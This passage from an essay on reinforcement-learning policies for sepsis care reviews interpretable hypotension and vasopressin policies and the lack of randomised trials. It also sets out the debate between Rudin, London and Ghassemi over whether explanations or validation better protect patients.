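The successful inspections did not depend on the table either, because doctors and researchers compared recommendations with what they knew about sepsis and could have done the same with a network. Raghu and colleagues did this with their deep version by sorting patients by severity. For patients with SOFA scores above 15, the network's choices differed from the doctors', and patients whose doses matched its recommendations did not have the best outcomes. Raghu and colleagues concluded that relying on the network for such patients might be unwise, probably because there were too few of them to learn from.

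### Policies that clinicians can review, and tests on patients

A policy that makes far fewer recommendations is easier for doctors to review. *An Interpretable RL Framework for Pre-Deployment Modeling in ICU Hypotension Management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to low blood pressure in intensive care. The method searches patient records for a small number of situations in which doctors treat similar patients very differently, traces what followed each choice, and makes recommendations only for those situations. Clinicians can check each recommendation and decide whether it is worth investigating at the bedside. Because doctors have already tried more than one treatment in these situations, the records also contain outcomes to compare. The comparison can still mislead if the doctors chose treatments for reasons that are missing from the records.

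*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025), published in *JAMA*, covers a single decision, when to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor in patients already receiving the usual one, norepinephrine. The system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%, and it recommended starting earlier. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment resembled the recommendation had lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.81) after adjustment for other differences. This effect is more plausible than a halving of mortality, and focusing on one decision about one drug leaves fewer ways for doctors' treatment to differ from the system's recommendations. The estimate still comes from old records, so unrecorded reasons for giving vasopressin early could explain some or all of the difference.

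Researchers have also reexamined how to divide time into periods. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) concerns the length of each period. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simulated trial to study how regrouping measurements in time affects safety.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose from a grid of treatments after receiving AI advice. The study compares how often they chose the treatment experts had rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always agreeing with the AI. It also distinguishes treatments the AI mentioned from neighbouring ones on the grid, because advice may influence a doctor who does not follow it exactly. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) likewise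 treats acceptance as more than a yes-or-no choice. Such experiments show how advice affects decisions, but expert ratings cannot establish whether more patients would survive.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned sepsis patients to treatment guided by one of these policies. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and would need prospective testing (testing on new patients). The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* makes the same criticism of another algorithm for sepsis fluids. In a prospective test in diabetes, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a reinforcement learning system to set insulin doses for 16 hospital patients, whose blood sugar fell. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show that the system did better than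 doctors.

### Rudin, London and Ghassemi

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one could do the job. Her first premise is that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, a doctor can't tell whether today's patient is in the other 10%. Her second premise is that interpretable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities.

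The AI Clinician's developers added an explanation of this kind. They trained separate models, called random forests, to predict when the system would recommend each drug, then listed the measurements that mattered most to those predictions. They took the list as evidence that the system's decisions were clinically interpretable. Jeter and colleagues objected that the list does not show why a particular patient should receive a particular dose. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that it does not explain individual cases, but defended it as a way to compare the AI Clinician's general priorities with the doctors'.

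Rudin's first premise applies to explanations that use a second model, but not to rerunning the policy with a different blood pressure to see whether the dose changes, which gives a correct but partial answer. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, cite the argument that interpretable models are safer, and convert trained networks into logic programs that closely approximate the networks. As with distilled trees, Rudin's objection still applies unless the hospital uses the program in place of the network.

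Sepsis records contain meaningful measurements, so Rudin's second premise may well be true there. But nobody can currently check it, because estimates from old records are not reliable enough to show whether a short list of rules treats sepsis as well as a network. Rudin could fairly answer that a table of 750 unnamed clusters is not what she means by an interpretable model. Even so, the table's main faults came from the data and the way its developers scored it, and a shorter policy trained on the same records could have the same faults.

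Alex John London took nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories have led them to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. He concludes that careful tests of whether something works protect patients better than an explanation does, and that insisting on explanations could mean giving up more accurate systems.

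A randomised trial would answer the question that divided the AI Clinician's developers and critics. If patients are randomly assigned to doctors who do or do not receive the recommendations, the two groups should be about equally ill at the start, including in ways that nobody recorded. The trial would work equally well whether the policy was a table or a neural network. But the sepsis policies have not been tested in such a trial, so London's argument does not yet support using any of them.

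Someone also has to decide whether a policy is safe enough to try. A new drug goes through laboratory work and small safety studies before a large trial, and inspecting a sepsis policy's recommendations can partly serve the same purpose. If an ethics committee knew that a policy withheld treatment from patients with very low blood pressure, it would have good reason to refuse a trial, whatever the policy's estimated value. Gottesman and colleagues similarly call interpretability a fallback for when researchers cannot measure quality directly.

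Unlike aspirin, a policy also gives different treatments to different patients, so a good average can hide harm to some of them. Suppose a policy reduces mortality from 10% to 8% among 900 moderately ill patients and raises it from 40% to 50% among 100 severely ill ones. It prevents 18 deaths and causes 10, so the trial would show a benefit overall. The researchers would find the harm only if they analysed the severely ill separately and the trial included enough of them. They would have known to look there from Raghu and colleagues' inspection by severity. A learned policy also may not work at another hospital, or at the same one a year later, according to the 2019 guidelines, whereas aspirin tablets are the same everywhere.

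In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam accept that explanations can help developers understand how a system behaves in general, but doubt their value for decisions about individual patients. A coloured patch on an X-ray may show which area influenced a model's output but not what in that area mattered, and doctors will tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Current methods also cannot guarantee that the explanation of a particular decision is correct. Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, over explanations for each patient.

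Atrey and colleagues had found the same weakness in saliency maps for Atari, and the criticism also applies to the AI Clinician's list of important measurements. A doctor would learn from the list that blood pressure and lactate matter in general, which every intensive care doctor knows. Even a faithful explanation would not show that the dose is right for a particular patient. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes the effect of treatment on individual sepsis outcomes as "largely unknowable" because the illness is so complex. A patient may die despite the best possible treatment or recover despite a poor one.

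Validation on other hospitals' records would not have been enough here, though. The AI Clinician had 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, and the same biases can affect an estimate however many records it uses. Looking at the recommendations themselves was what revealed implausible treatment. This does not contradict Ghassemi and colleagues, since researchers were checking the system before use and not explaining a dose to a doctor in a hurry. (Whether a patient has a legal right to an explanation is a separate matter.)

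Rudin and Ghassemi's group both distrust explanations added afterwards, but Rudin recommends a simpler model and Ghassemi's group recommends better testing. The disagreement with London matters most where a good trial is possible but an interpretable model would be clearly less accurate, and nobody has shown that sepsis is such a case. A trial of one decision, such as when to start vasopressin, would be much easier to run than a trial of 25 treatments in 750 states, and doctors could review the policy beforehand.
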